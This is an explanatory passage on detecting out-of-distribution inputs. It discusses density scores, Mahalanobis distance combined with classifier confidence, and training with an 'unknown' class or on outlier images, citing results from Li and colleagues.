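Density can also reflect distinctions that don't matter to the user. In another of their examples, the familiar data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that learns the breeds will score every dog as more unusual than any cat. That difference in scores doesn't help someone who wants to detect aeroplanes.

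If OOD inputs were spread evenly over the feature space, p_OOD would be constant and low density would be the ideal warning. Choosing the features therefore also means choosing which inputs to expect, as choosing a kernel does for a Gaussian process.

Distance and disagreement can miss different inputs, so combining them might help. Li and colleagues tried a simpler combination, adding the Mahalanobis score to the classifier's confidence. This helped some networks detect textures but had no clear advantage on two other OOD sets.

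Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs can also supply the missing half of the ratio. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "unknown". It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the third class but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. Training a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a large collection of other images improved detection on most of their tests, but reduced accuracy on altered or newly collected images of the familiar classes by more than 10%.
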